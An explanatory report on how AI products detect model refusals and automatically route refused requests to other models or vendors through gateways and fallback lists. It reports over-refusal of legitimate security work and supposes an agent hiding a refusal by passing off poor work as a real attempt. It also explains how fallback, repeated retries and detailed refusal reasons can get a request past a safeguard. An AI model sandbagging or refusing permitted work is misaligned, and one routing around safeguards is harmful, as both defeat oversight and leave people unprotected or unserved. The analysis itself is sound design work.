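# Sending a task to another AI vendor's agent after the first one refuses

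## Vendors, agents, gateways and refusals

Many software products use AI models from more than one company. When one company's model refuses a task, such a product can send it to another company's model, and some products do so automatically. This uses the same backup mechanism that keeps a service running when a supplier breaks down. Unlike a breakdown, a refusal is a decision not to carry out a request on policy or safety grounds, and the company behind it may have had a good reason, a bad one, or one that applies only to itself.

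In this report, a vendor is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that offers an AI model or agent under its own usage policy, the published rules on what customers may use the model for. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a program that runs code. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the maker cannot control what people then do with them.

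### How one product comes to use several vendors

Companies usually use more than one AI vendor for practical reasons, such as performance and reliability. In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, a company that sells software for managing AI models, 93% said that different models do better at different jobs. CIO&Leader's *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale* reports data from the monitoring company Datadog showing that about 5% of AI requests fail in live use and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. A company with a second vendor ready can keep working through such overloads, which are unrelated to policy.

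Companies commonly use several AI vendors, but it is harder to establish how many products pass tasks between them, or how often. In the same data, 69% of companies use three or more models, but all three can come from one vendor. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* gives OpenAI a 63% share among its customers, down from 75% a year earlier, while Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained 20 and 23 percentage points. Okta, which runs sign-in systems for more than 20,000 organisations, found that most of its enterprise customers used AI products from more than one parent company in June 2026. Okta's count includes an employee using two vendors' apps in separate windows, but not a company that reaches its models through a shared gateway.

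Software can do that through a gateway, which passes a request to one of many models. The part that picks the model is called the router. With a gateway such as OpenRouter, a product company writes its software once, in one format, and can supply an ordered list of models. If the first model does not deliver an answer, the gateway sends the request to the next, a step called a fallback.

The other way is to use an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents. Vendors now support this themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI published a plugin for Claude Code, the coding agent of its competitor Anthropic. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), the plugin lets a Claude Code user have OpenAI's agent Codex review code or take over an investigation. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), some security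 companies have also built systems that use a mix of models to find bugs and analyse malicious software, and one of them, Aisle, combines vendors' proprietary models with open-weight models that it has trained further on its own security expertise.

This arrangement involves four kinds of party. The end user types the request and often cannot tell which model will answer it. The product company builds the software, chooses the vendors and deals with them as a customer. The gateway may be a separate business or part of the product company's own software. Each vendor runs its model, applies its own policy and sees the requests sent to it, but may not see what other vendors received or answered. OpenRouter reports which model answered, so the product company can look it up, but whether the end user learns it depends on the product.

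### Why vendors refuse different things

Vendors' models differ widely in how often they refuse the same requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 questions about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. The questions formed 47 sets of three, and the questions in each set differed mainly in the protein: a harmless human one, one from a risky organism, and one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Three of the models refused almost none of 15 separate requests that described plainly harmful work, which any careful model should refuse.

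In a model refusal, the model itself declines the task in its answer. A classifier block comes from a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* gives a different format for each. A technical error, such as an overload or a badly formed request, involves no judgement about whether the task is acceptable.

Vendors differ widely in how much they rely on classifier blocks and on the model's own refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 test prompts to six models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 794 classifier blocks and 790 refusals by the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 146 blocks and 1,029 model refusals, and Google's two models had 38 and 19 blocks. Most of the prompts came from collections of harmless prompts that look alarming, and 517 of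 the 794 blocks on Opus 5 fell on prompts that the collections' makers had marked as benign. Some of those blocks were probably mistaken refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the vendor's own policy allows, but a benchmark's benign label does not establish that the vendor's policy allows a request.

Vendors differ in what they refuse partly because they are subject to different laws. Those laws can penalize a vendor for every forbidden answer but never for a needless refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives the vendor a reason to refuse well beyond what the law requires.

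Chinese censorship rules require vendors to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues gave models the same political requests and changed only the place they concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China than when it was a foreign or invented country. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce this pattern, but the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or developers' own choices caused it. On harmless biology questions, by contrast, Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models, though a comparison of ten models with six could have missed a moderate one.

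Vendors also have reason to guard a very capable model more heavily than a modest one, because it could do more harm. A strong model may give expert help on a question where a weak one might add little to a textbook. Weidener and colleagues cite a virology test on which OpenAI's o3, by now an old model, beat 94% of the specialists. Jordan's counts partly fit this pattern, since the classifier in front of Opus 5 stopped 794 prompts and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such blocks. But the weaker model was not more permissive. Haiku 4.5 itself wrote 1,990 refusals, more than Opus 5's classifier blocks and written refusals combined.

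Vendors mostly have a commercial interest in answering. A refusal partway through an automated biology pipeline stops the whole pipeline, and Weidener and colleagues note that vendors now openly compete on how rarely they refuse by mistake. Some vendors try to keep professional customers by checking who they are, an arrangement generally called trusted access. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) describes two such schemes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which give verified security workers fewer automatic refusals but still ban clearly harmful acts.

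Reputation is the hardest motive for outsiders to detect. A vendor may refuse a lawful and fairly safe request because the answer would look bad in a newspaper, but it is unlikely to say so. Weidener and colleagues sorted the stated grounds for refusal into 16 categories, which include controversial topics and the avoidance of stereotypes but not the vendor's reputation. Stated grounds reveal little anyway. In that test, 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models fell into a single category, "safety policy". A customer who receives such a refusal learns that a rule applied but must guess its purpose.

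### A refused request and the next vendor on the list

Suppose a company finds a file of suspicious code on one of its servers. A security engineer asks the company's orchestrator, which the company built on vendor A's model, to find out what the code does. The orchestrator sends the file through a gateway to vendor B's agent with a request to examine it. B's agent refuses, and vendor C is next on the gateway's list.

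This request is innocent, but B's refusal is easy to understand, because a criminal testing whether malicious code works could send the same file with the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused more often when told that the work was authorised. The models dated from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the problem remains. The file itself may also cause the refusal. The security company ESET, in *GuardBreaker*, and Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, report malicious code in which attackers had planted text to make an AI analyst refuse.

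Whether a model refuses is also partly a matter of chance. Jordan took the benign and merely controversial prompts that each model had refused and sent them to the same model four more times. For most models, about one in ten of these prompts then got a mix of refusals and answers, though Jordan treats this figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

B's refusal determines only what B will do. Whether anyone asks C depends on decisions made at four points, one of them long before the file turned up.

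1. The company's developers write the list. They place C after B, and they may also choose what counts as a reason to move on. On OpenRouter, switching to a different model is off until the customer supplies a list. Once there is one, an outage, an overload, an overlong request and a moderation refusal can all send the request down it. Developers who had only outages in mind may thus have decided about refusals as well.

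2. The gateway applies the list. If it recognises B's answer as a refusal, and the rule covers refusals, the router sends the file to C and nobody thinks about the matter again. If B's refusal looks to the gateway like an ordinary answer, it goes back to the orchestrator.

3. The orchestrator reads the refusal and picks the next step. It can report to the engineer, reword the request, leave the file unexamined or call C itself. The company's instructions shape that choice, and so does the way vendor A trained the model, which gives A some influence over a request that only B has refused. Campbell and colleagues worry about an agent that gets no help at this stage and reports the job as done while the system stays exposed.

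4. The engineer decides, if the orchestrator reports back. The engineer knows where the file came from and can find out whether the company has authorised the analysis, which B had no means of checking. When the gateway or the orchestrator has already moved on, the engineer simply receives C's analysis and may never hear of B's refusal.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a similar situation in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading models that vendors run on their own servers. The vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the refusing model came from a leading American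 company, which Hugging Face did not name. The staff then did the analysis with an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was sharing its experience with the vendors.

That case differs from the example in two ways. People who knew what had happened chose to switch, at a point like the engineer's, whereas a fallback list can switch with no one watching. Also, the second model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so no second vendor received the request. In the example, the request goes to vendor C, which has its own usage policy and doesn't know what B has just done.

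The company has to decide whether to ask C at all, since B may have refused by mistake or may have noticed a real problem. If it does ask, it also has to decide whether to tell C that B refused, which might help C judge the request or might only prompt C to copy the refusal. A third question is whether B could find out that the file it turned down went to a competitor a moment later.

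## How software learns that a model has refused

In the example, vendor B's refusal reaches the gateway as data with named fields, and the gateway's software has to recognise it as a refusal. The field or code that identifies it is the refusal signal. Each reply also carries an HTTP status number, which web software uses to tell successes from failures. A status of 200 means success, one in the 400s means the server rejected the request, and one in the 500s means the server itself failed. Vendors assign these numbers to refusals differently. Anthropic sends its classifier blocks as successes, Google's current interface sends blocks as errors, and OpenAI does both.

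### Anthropic's refusal fields

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the reply has status 200. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists its fields. The first to check is `stop_reason`, which records why the model stopped writing. After an ordinary finished answer it reads `end_turn`, and after a block it reads `refusal`. A second field, `stop_details`, holds a sentence of explanation, whose wording may change, and a category, which takes one of these values:

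- `cyber`: the request could enable cyber harm, such as malware.
- `bio`: it could enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods.
- `frontier_llm`: it could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.
- `reasoning_extraction`: it asks the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer.
- `general_harms`: it falls under some other part of the usage policy.
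- null: the refusal matches no named category. This is a normal, permanent value, so software should not wait for a better one.

For every named category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger a refusal. If vendor B were Anthropic, a classifier block on the suspicious file would probably be labeled `cyber`. The engineer would learn which area of policy applied, but not whether the classifier had mistaken an analyst for an attacker. The category could also matter to vendor C, because a `bio` refusal concerns a danger to the public that C presumably wants to avoid too, while a `frontier_llm` refusal enforces a restriction in Anthropic's own terms.

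These refusals return HTTP status 200, so a company that watches only for errors will never notice them. In a bulk submission, a refused request even has the result type `succeeded`.

Anthropic's documents have given conflicting accounts of whether `refusal` marks only refusals by safety classifiers or also those Claude writes itself. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in June, in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that it marks both. Anthropic likewise told users of an earlier version of its agent software that the value meant the model had declined. But its current documents attribute the value to safety classifiers (*Stop reasons and fallback*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2) and list the model's own refusals as standard text responses. Developers should therefore expect a refusal in Claude's own words to look like any other finished answer.

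In Jordan's test, software that checked only `stop_reason` would have caught about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals and none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI describes its refusal signals in several documents, chiefly *Get a model response*, *Cybersecurity checks* and *Misalignment monitoring*. Google has two formats. *Safety settings* covers the one for its current Interactions API, and *Safety and content filters* covers the one on Google Cloud. Microsoft applies its own filters to the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service.

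| Vendor | What happened | What the software receives | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model declined | A part of the answer labelled `refusal` | Free text |
| OpenAI | A filter cut the answer short | An incomplete answer marked `content_filter` | None beyond the mark |
| OpenAI | A biology or cybersecurity safeguard stepped in | An error with the code `bio_policy` or `cyber_policy` | The code and a message |
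| OpenAI | A monitor stopped an agent | HTTP 403 and the code `misalignment_policy_violation` | Sometimes a type and an explanation |
| Google, Interactions API | A filter blocked the request or the answer | HTTP 400 | `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` |
| Google Cloud | A filter blocked the request | A `blockReason` field | `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `OTHER` or unspecified |
| Google Cloud | A filter blocked the answer | A `finishReason` field, with the text removed | A code such as `SAFETY`, sometimes with scores for each type of harm |
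| Microsoft Azure | A filter blocked the request | HTTP 400 | The risk category |
| Microsoft Azure | A filter blocked the answer | The mark `content_filter`, normally with no text | The risk category |

OpenAI's `refusal` label is the only signal in the table for a refusal by the model itself. OpenAI explains it in its guide to structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed format, such as a form with set fields. A refusal may not fit that format, so it has a separate label. The source of the refusal is still unclear, because the guide's main text attributes it to the model, while the comments in its sample code attribute it to OpenAI's safety system.

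OpenAI's `cyber_policy` code can mean that a single request looked suspicious. It can also mean that a customer's traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model, for one user or for the customer's whole organisation. A gateway that mistakes the second case for the first would treat the file as the cause of the refusal, when B was refusing everything from that customer.

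The misalignment code concerns the agent's conduct. OpenAI's monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it moves sensitive data or makes destructive changes. OpenAI states that a flag does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* similarly says that a notice that a check is running does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. These signals show only that OpenAI stopped or delayed something.

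The way Google signals a block has changed between API formats. According to a reply in the *FinishReason* thread on Google's developer forum, blocked requests came back with status 200 and the reason inside the response. On the Interactions API, a block is an error. Google Cloud's `OTHER` code covers every remaining reason for a block, and Google's explanation of it mentions unsupported languages. A gateway that counts `OTHER` as a refusal may therefore be counting requests in unsupported languages.

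The codes may not matter much for most Gemini refusals, though. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, but some protections, such as those for child safety, are always on. With the adjustable filters off, most ordinary refusals have to come from the model's own text, and neither Google format has a code for those. This fits the small number of blocks Jordan counted on Google's models.

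### What gateways and tools lose in translation

A product that uses four vendors would need separate code for each of these formats. Gateways spare developers this work by translating each vendor's signal into a common one, but the translation discards information.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, sorts failures into three groups. According to its *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, content-policy errors from every vendor become a single `ContentPolicyViolationError`, requests too long for the model become another type, and everything else goes into a general group. A product company can give each group its own list of backup models. The grouping separates refusals from outages, but software that reads only the error type can't distinguish a biology refusal from a cybersecurity one.

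The scheme also starts from errors, but Anthropic returns a classifier block as a successful reply. Unless LiteLLM's code converts that reply into an error, it will pass through as an answer. LiteLLM could also fail to recognise some vendor's policy error, which would put the request in the general group with overloads and crashes. The gateway's logs might not reveal either mistake. For each request, LiteLLM records how many fallbacks it attempted and which model the customer first asked for. Neither entry shows whether a refusal or an outage caused the switch.

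Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, translates refusals differently. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect renames Anthropic's `refusal` to `content_filter`, OpenAI's term for an answer cut short, but keeps `stop_details` beside it. A program that reads both fields loses little information. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output, and the test typically scores it zero, the same as a failed attempt. To distinguish the two, testers can turn on a setting that reports refusals as errors.

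The Inspect and Anthropic documents also differ on whether the first model's refusal category is reported when a second Claude model answers instead. UK AISI states in the Inspect documents that it is not. Anthropic describes a marker that shows where the second model takes over and includes the category. The sample replies that Bricken and colleagues published in June have the marker without the category, so the Inspect documents probably describe an older format, from before Anthropic added the category. The category is now reported, although it can be null. Later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the second model, and those carry no marker because no model refused them.

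Translation can be more careful. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for when a classifier intervened, a safety filter removed content, or a guardrail halted the model. OpenRouter's *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent* describes a separate OpenAI-style content part for refusals, which contains text but no category.

### Refusals that send no signal

The most common unsignalled refusal is a polite paragraph explaining that the model can't help. The reply ends normally, and the gateway delivers it as the answer. Software can catch such a refusal only from its text, by matching typical phrases or having another model judge it. Both methods make mistakes. They may flag a report on suspicious code because it contains the words "I cannot determine", or miss a refusal because it opens with two helpful paragraphs about malware in general.

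An empty answer is also an unreliable sign of refusal. A classifier that blocks a request before Claude starts writing leaves the content empty. Anthropic explains that Claude also sometimes returns nothing because it considers its turn finished, typically after receiving tool results. Only `stop_reason` separates the two cases, but on Anthropic's Managed Agents service it may read `end_turn` even when the turn was refused. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check `stop_details` as well, though it can also be null on a refused turn.

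Partial answers cause a different problem. A classifier may stop a response after the model has written several paragraphs. Anthropic tells developers to discard that text, but a product that shows text as it arrives has already shown it to the user. OpenAI sometimes holds back the stream while it runs further checks, and if the checks fail, the request stops and no text appears. A model can also answer only part of a request, for instance by outlining what the suspicious code does but leaving out how it spreads. No vendor field in the table marks that kind of omission.

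A refusal would be hardest to detect if the model did poor work and presented it as a real attempt. The reply would end normally and appear to contain an answer, and a single poor result looks much like an honest failure at a hard task. The orchestrator would have no reason to try another vendor or alert anyone. If vendor B's agent did this with the suspicious file and reported finding nothing dangerous, the engineer would be worse off than after an open refusal, because the company might leave malicious code running on its server.

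### Refusals between agents

When an orchestrator hands a task to another company's agent, the two may communicate through a shared protocol instead of a vendor's own format. One such protocol is A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents pass whole tasks to one another. It has a "rejected" state for tasks the agent has decided not to do, and a separate "failed" state. The agent can attach a message explaining why it rejected a task, but A2A has no standard list of reasons, so the orchestrator has to interpret free text. "Rejected" may also mean that the task is outside the agent's speciality.

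MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data, and some developers wrap an entire agent as an MCP tool. In the November 2025 version, a tool reports a problem by marking its result as an error and adding text, and the mark is the same for a refusal as for a crash. MCP also lets a tool request text from the calling program's model. The standard stop reasons for that text do not include refusal, though developers may add their own. When a model refuses during such an exchange, Inspect sends the tool an MCP error. UK AISI notes that Inspect also sends an MCP error when the exchange exceeds a limit.

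Neither protocol has a standard field for an agent to ask the caller not to take the task elsewhere, and none of the vendor signals in the table has one either. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's instruction to developers to stop an agent's further actions after a misalignment block and not to retry the blocked workflow automatically. Software cannot read that instruction in the reply, and it applies to an agent that may be misbehaving, not to a forbidden request. Some other signals include suggestions to retry. Google's sample error includes a request that the customer modify the input and try again, and Anthropic can name another Claude model to try when an automatic switch between Claude models has failed.

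### Whether a clear signal helps or harms

A clear refusal signal lets an honest orchestrator pause the task, record the refusal and ask the engineer, who knows where the file came from. The refusal's category can help the engineer judge what happened. A `cyber` refusal during malware analysis is unsurprising, and the engineer may reasonably suspect a mistake. A `bio` refusal during the same work would be strange enough to suggest that someone had planted text in the file, as in the attacks that ESET and Markovic reported.

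The same field helps a program whose owner wants a forbidden answer. The program can try the next vendor without first interpreting a paragraph, and it can use the category to look for a vendor with looser rules on that subject. A detailed reason could also help someone learn where a safeguard's limits lie by sending many variations of a request, which is an argument for keeping explanations short. Google Cloud's numerical scores reveal little worth hiding, even though they seem the riskiest, because they come from filters that customers can adjust or turn off.

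On balance, a simple label saying that the model refused seems worth having. A person can recognise a refusal at a glance, and a cheap model can do it thousands of times an hour, so hiding the label would slow a determined misuser only slightly. Honest developers are much less likely to build a refusal detector and will depend on whatever field the vendor supplies. A detailed reason for the refusal is harder to justify, because honest developers mostly need the broad category, while misusers gain more from each extra detail. Misusers could easily ignore a standard request not to retry elsewhere, but it would require honest developers to decide whether to use their backup models after a refusal.

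## Automatic fallback across vendors and within one vendor

Once software can recognise a refusal, its developers can choose what it does next. Many gateways offer a fallback, which is a short loop:

1. The product company supplies a list of models in order of preference, and the gateway sends the request to the first.
2. The gateway checks the reply for a trigger, such as an error code, a timeout or a refusal signal.
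3. If it finds none, it returns the reply, usually with some record of which model wrote it.
4. If it finds one, it may try the same model again. After that it sends the same request to the next model and returns to step 2.
5. If the list runs out, the gateway returns the last error.

The loop doesn't use any information about why a model refused, so the choice of trigger matters a great deal. If only technical failures trigger the fallback, it keeps the service running and any refusal goes back to the user. If refusals also trigger it, the user sees a refusal only when every model on the list refuses. Vendor B's refusal of the suspicious file would then have no effect unless C and every vendor after it also refused.

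### What counts as a trigger

OpenRouter has two backup mechanisms. The first applies when several companies host the same model. If one host fails, OpenRouter sends the request to another by default, so the engineer in the example would still get an answer from B's model. The second is an optional list of different models that the customer provides. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger a switch to another model on the list by default.

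OpenRouter treats both refusals and overlong requests as problems with one model that another model can solve. For an overlong request, it suggests a model that accepts longer ones, and for a moderation refusal, it suggests an "unfiltered" one. Switching to an unfiltered model is reasonable if the filter made a mistake, but it also bypasses the filter when the refusal was correct, and the gateway can't distinguish the two cases from an error code.

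OpenRouter switches models only on errors, so a refusal that arrives as an ordinary reply does not trigger a switch. OpenRouter warns customers about this and tells them to check replies themselves. As with LiteLLM, Anthropic's classifier blocks would trigger a switch only if OpenRouter first converted them into errors, and OpenRouter does not say whether it does.

A developer can also get OpenRouter's rules by accident. Developers turn on Anthropic's own fallback feature with a setting called `fallbacks`. OpenRouter accepts a setting with the same name and format but uses its own routing. On Anthropic's servers, the setting takes effect only after a refusal and sends the request only to certain Claude models. On OpenRouter, it also takes effect after overloads and outages, and Anthropic's check on the next model doesn't apply. A company that moves its code from one service to the other by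 changing a web address could therefore also change its policy on refusals.

LiteLLM has a separate list of backups for content-policy errors, so a company can name backups for outages without naming any for refusals. But LiteLLM presents switching vendors after a refusal as a normal use of that list, and its example sends requests that break Microsoft Azure's content policy to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. LiteLLM also has a default list, which it describes as covering the failure of any model. A company that sets a default list and leaves the content-policy list empty should test what happens to a refusal before assuming it won't go to a backup.

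The next vendor may also receive less information than the first. Some vendors encrypt the reasoning their models return, so the customer can send it back on later turns but no other vendor can read it. When LiteLLM switches vendors, it drops whatever the new model cannot decrypt but keeps any readable summaries. If B's agent had examined part of the file on an earlier turn and begun to suspect something, C might receive the conversation without those suspicions.

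Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, uses a simpler rule in its gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Fallbacks*, the gateway moves to the next model when a request returns an error or takes too long. It has no separate rule for refusals, so whether a refusal triggers a fallback depends on how the vendor formats it.

Suppose B is Anthropic and its classifier blocks the suspicious file. The reply has status 200, so the gateway doesn't detect an error. It returns the refusal to the orchestrator with a `cf-aig-step` header of 0, which means the first model handled the request successfully, and doesn't send the file to C. If B is Google instead, its Interactions API returns the block with status 400. The gateway treats this as an error and sends the file to C, a competitor, even if Google refused for the same reason as Anthropic.

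Automatic fallback can also go against a vendor's instructions. A gateway that treats OpenAI's misalignment block like any other error will pass the request to the next model, although OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically.

Cloudflare customers can also have the gateway resend a failed request to the same vendor. Cloudflare's *Automatically retry on upstream provider failures on AI Gateway* (2026) allows up to five attempts, with pauses of 0.1 to 5 seconds. Retrying makes sense when the vendor is overloaded. If the error was a refusal, the gateway sends the same prompt to the same model again, which usually fails but sometimes produces an answer by chance, as Jordan's repeated prompts showed.

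Cloudflare is replacing the interface behind these lists. Its *Universal Endpoint (Deprecated)* page directs new customers to Dynamic Routing, while the old interface continues to work for existing ones. In Dynamic Routing, a customer builds a route out of steps, and each model step has two exits, `success` and `fallback`. A refusal has to take one of these, because there is no third exit to send it to a person, for example.

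### A switch made only for outages

GitLab, whose platform software teams use to store and build their code, has a fallback procedure that is unrelated to refusals. Its staff follow the *AI Gateway* runbook, a set of instructions, when a company that supplies GitLab's AI models has an outage or its service becomes severely degraded.

A staff member changes a stored setting that lists the models for each feature, files a change request to record it, and restarts the service. This takes two to five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 for an ordinary update. When the incident ends, staff remove the change. The runbook's example moves GitLab's chat assistant and code generator from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's cloud to the same model on Amazon's.

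The switch applies to every request for a feature, not just those that a model has refused. The model stays the same, so its trained refusals do too, although a different cloud may add different filters. The setting would also accept another company's model. If GitLab used one during an outage, some requests that Claude refuses might get answers for a few hours as a side effect.

### Anthropic's fallback between Claude models

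Anthropic's own feature, by contrast, runs only when a safety classifier refuses a request. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the developer gets the error. After a refusal, Anthropic retries the request on another Claude model within the same call, so the user waits slightly longer and gets one answer.

In the default mode, Anthropic picks the second model according to the category of the refusal. If it recommends no model for a category, the refusal stands. One such category is `reasoning_extraction`, where Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead. Developers can also choose up to three fallback models themselves, which the servers try in order. Each must be on the list of permitted targets that Anthropic publishes for the first model. If every model refuses, the user gets the last refusal.

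These limits apply to the version that runs on Anthropic's servers. For models and cloud platforms that this version does not cover, Anthropic supplies code that does the retry in the customer's own software. It also explains how to write a retry by hand. In both cases the customer's code picks the next model, and a handwritten retry could just as easily call another vendor.

If the classifier stops the first model before it writes anything, the second model starts from the original request. If the first model has written part of an answer and the product is displaying it live, the second model continues from that text. The user may then read an answer that two models wrote, with a marker in the data where the second model took over. If the product waits for the whole answer, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts again.

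Anthropic also stores the outcome for about an hour, a feature it calls sticky routing. Later turns in the same conversation go straight to the model that answered, which avoids another attempt that the classifier would probably block. Anthropic stores the model's name and a hash, a short code computed from the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves. It does not guarantee the routing, so a later turn may still go to the first model. Sticky routing is a disadvantage for someone whose first refusal was a mistake, because the conversation can stay on the second model even after it has moved to a harmless subject. A simple gateway list does not store the outcome and would send each new turn to B first.

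The `fallbacks` setting does not extend to helper agents, so if an agent delegates work from inside a tool, each helper's call needs its own setting, or a refusal will stop that part of the task. Anthropic calls a request without the setting "unprotected", meaning that a refusal would reach the user. It recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for any gap between the two. Such an alert would help developers find unanswered requests, but not refusals that needed review before another model answered.

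### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI has also moved requests to weaker models, though its methods have changed several times during 2026. In February, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it would route some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model then rated how dangerous they were.

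OpenAI tested that second model on deliberately difficult examples that security experts had labelled. It caught 88.8% of the harmful or high-risk responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were harmful or high-risk. For users' prompts, the figures were 77.8% and 37.1%. The proportion of false alarms may be quite different in ordinary use, and OpenAI had chosen to accept more of them to miss fewer dangerous cases. When false alarms are this common, rerouting has a clear advantage over blocking because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

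Vaughan (2026) described in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* how automatic fallback worked in OpenAI's agent Codex in April. When a classifier flagged a request, OpenAI sent it to GPT-5.2, displayed a notice in the product and recorded the model's name in the logs. After repeated flags, OpenAI rerouted all requests from that account, whatever the subject, until the user went through trusted access or the restriction ended. Users had reported dozens of cases in which ordinary development work set off the classifier.

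With GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave users more choice over flagged requests. They could wait for an extra safety check or retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that did not use the check. OpenAI promised that Codex would not silently switch models through this control. In a later version of the same help article, OpenAI still describes the check but no longer mentions the retry.

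OpenAI now relies on `cyber_policy` errors and does not reroute requests on its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A customer who loses access can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI says Codex has different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the flagship model it released in September, describes blocked responses, account restrictions and stricter refusals by the model itself for high-risk users. These measures do not include rerouting, although restricting an account's access to advanced capabilities could still leave the user with a weaker model. It is unclear whether Codex still reroutes requests.

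The stricter refusals are an alternative to fallback. OpenAI keeps a suspicious user on the same model instead of switching them to a weaker one, but has the model refuse most of the dual-use security work (work that could serve attack or defence) that it would normally do.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Trigger | Who picks the next model | Limits on that model | What the customer or user sees |
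|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Any error by default, including moderation flags | The customer | None based on vendor or capability | The name of the model that answered |
| LiteLLM, content-policy list | A content-policy error | The customer | Only models the customer has set up | The original model and number of fallbacks, in the logs |
| Cloudflare | An error or a timeout | The customer | Only models the customer has set up | A step number in the reply |
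| GitLab | An outage or severe degradation | GitLab's staff | The runbook's examples keep the same model | An internal change request |
| Anthropic, default mode | A classifier refusal | Anthropic, by refusal category | Claude models only, and none for some categories | The model's name and a marker at the switch |
| Anthropic, named models | A classifier refusal | The customer | Up to three permitted Claude models | The model's name and a marker at the switch |
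| OpenAI's Codex, April 2026 | A cybersecurity flag, or repeated flags on an account | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | A notice, and the model's name in the logs |
| OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.6 | An extra safety check | The user | GPT-5.6 Luna | An offer to retry |
| OpenAI's API, now | No switch | Nobody | None | An error or a loss of access |

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fallback designs, the vendor that refused also limits where the request can go next. On the three gateways, the customer chooses where it goes, usually before making the request, and B has no part in the choice.

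### Matching safeguards to capability

Anthropic says it sets safeguards for each model and each policy category "in line with the model's capability". A weaker Anthropic model may therefore answer a request after a stronger one refuses it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every thousand people who send a certain request is an attacker. A strong model's answer would let that attacker do $1 million of damage they couldn't otherwise do, so each answer does $1,000 of harm on average. A weak model's answer would add only $10,000 of damage, or $10 per answer. If a helpful answer is worth $100 to each honest user, the vendor should stop the strong model and let the weak one answer. The two decisions are consistent because the sender is equally likely to be an attacker in both cases, and only how much the answer would help an attacker differs.

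The argument has limits even within one company. If the request makes it obvious that the sender is an attacker, the weak model's answer does the full $10,000 of harm, so the weak model should refuse too. The argument also assumes that the answer is only the weak model's work. When a second Claude model continues from text that a stronger one wrote, the user also gets some of the stronger model's help, even though the classifier stopped that model before it finished. And a weaker model does not always refuse less, as Jordan's counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 showed.

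The main difficulty with fallback between vendors is that nobody may have compared the two models. Anthropic can test both Claude models before it permits a switch between them. Vendor B has not approved C's model as a substitute, and customers order the models in a gateway list by their own preference, which may reflect price or reliability. OpenRouter recommends putting the most reliable model last. The next model could easily be the stronger one. In OpenAI's tests on working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts each, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Analyzing the suspicious file takes this kind of work, so a list that led from a model like Sol to one like Astra would send the task to a more capable model after a refusal.

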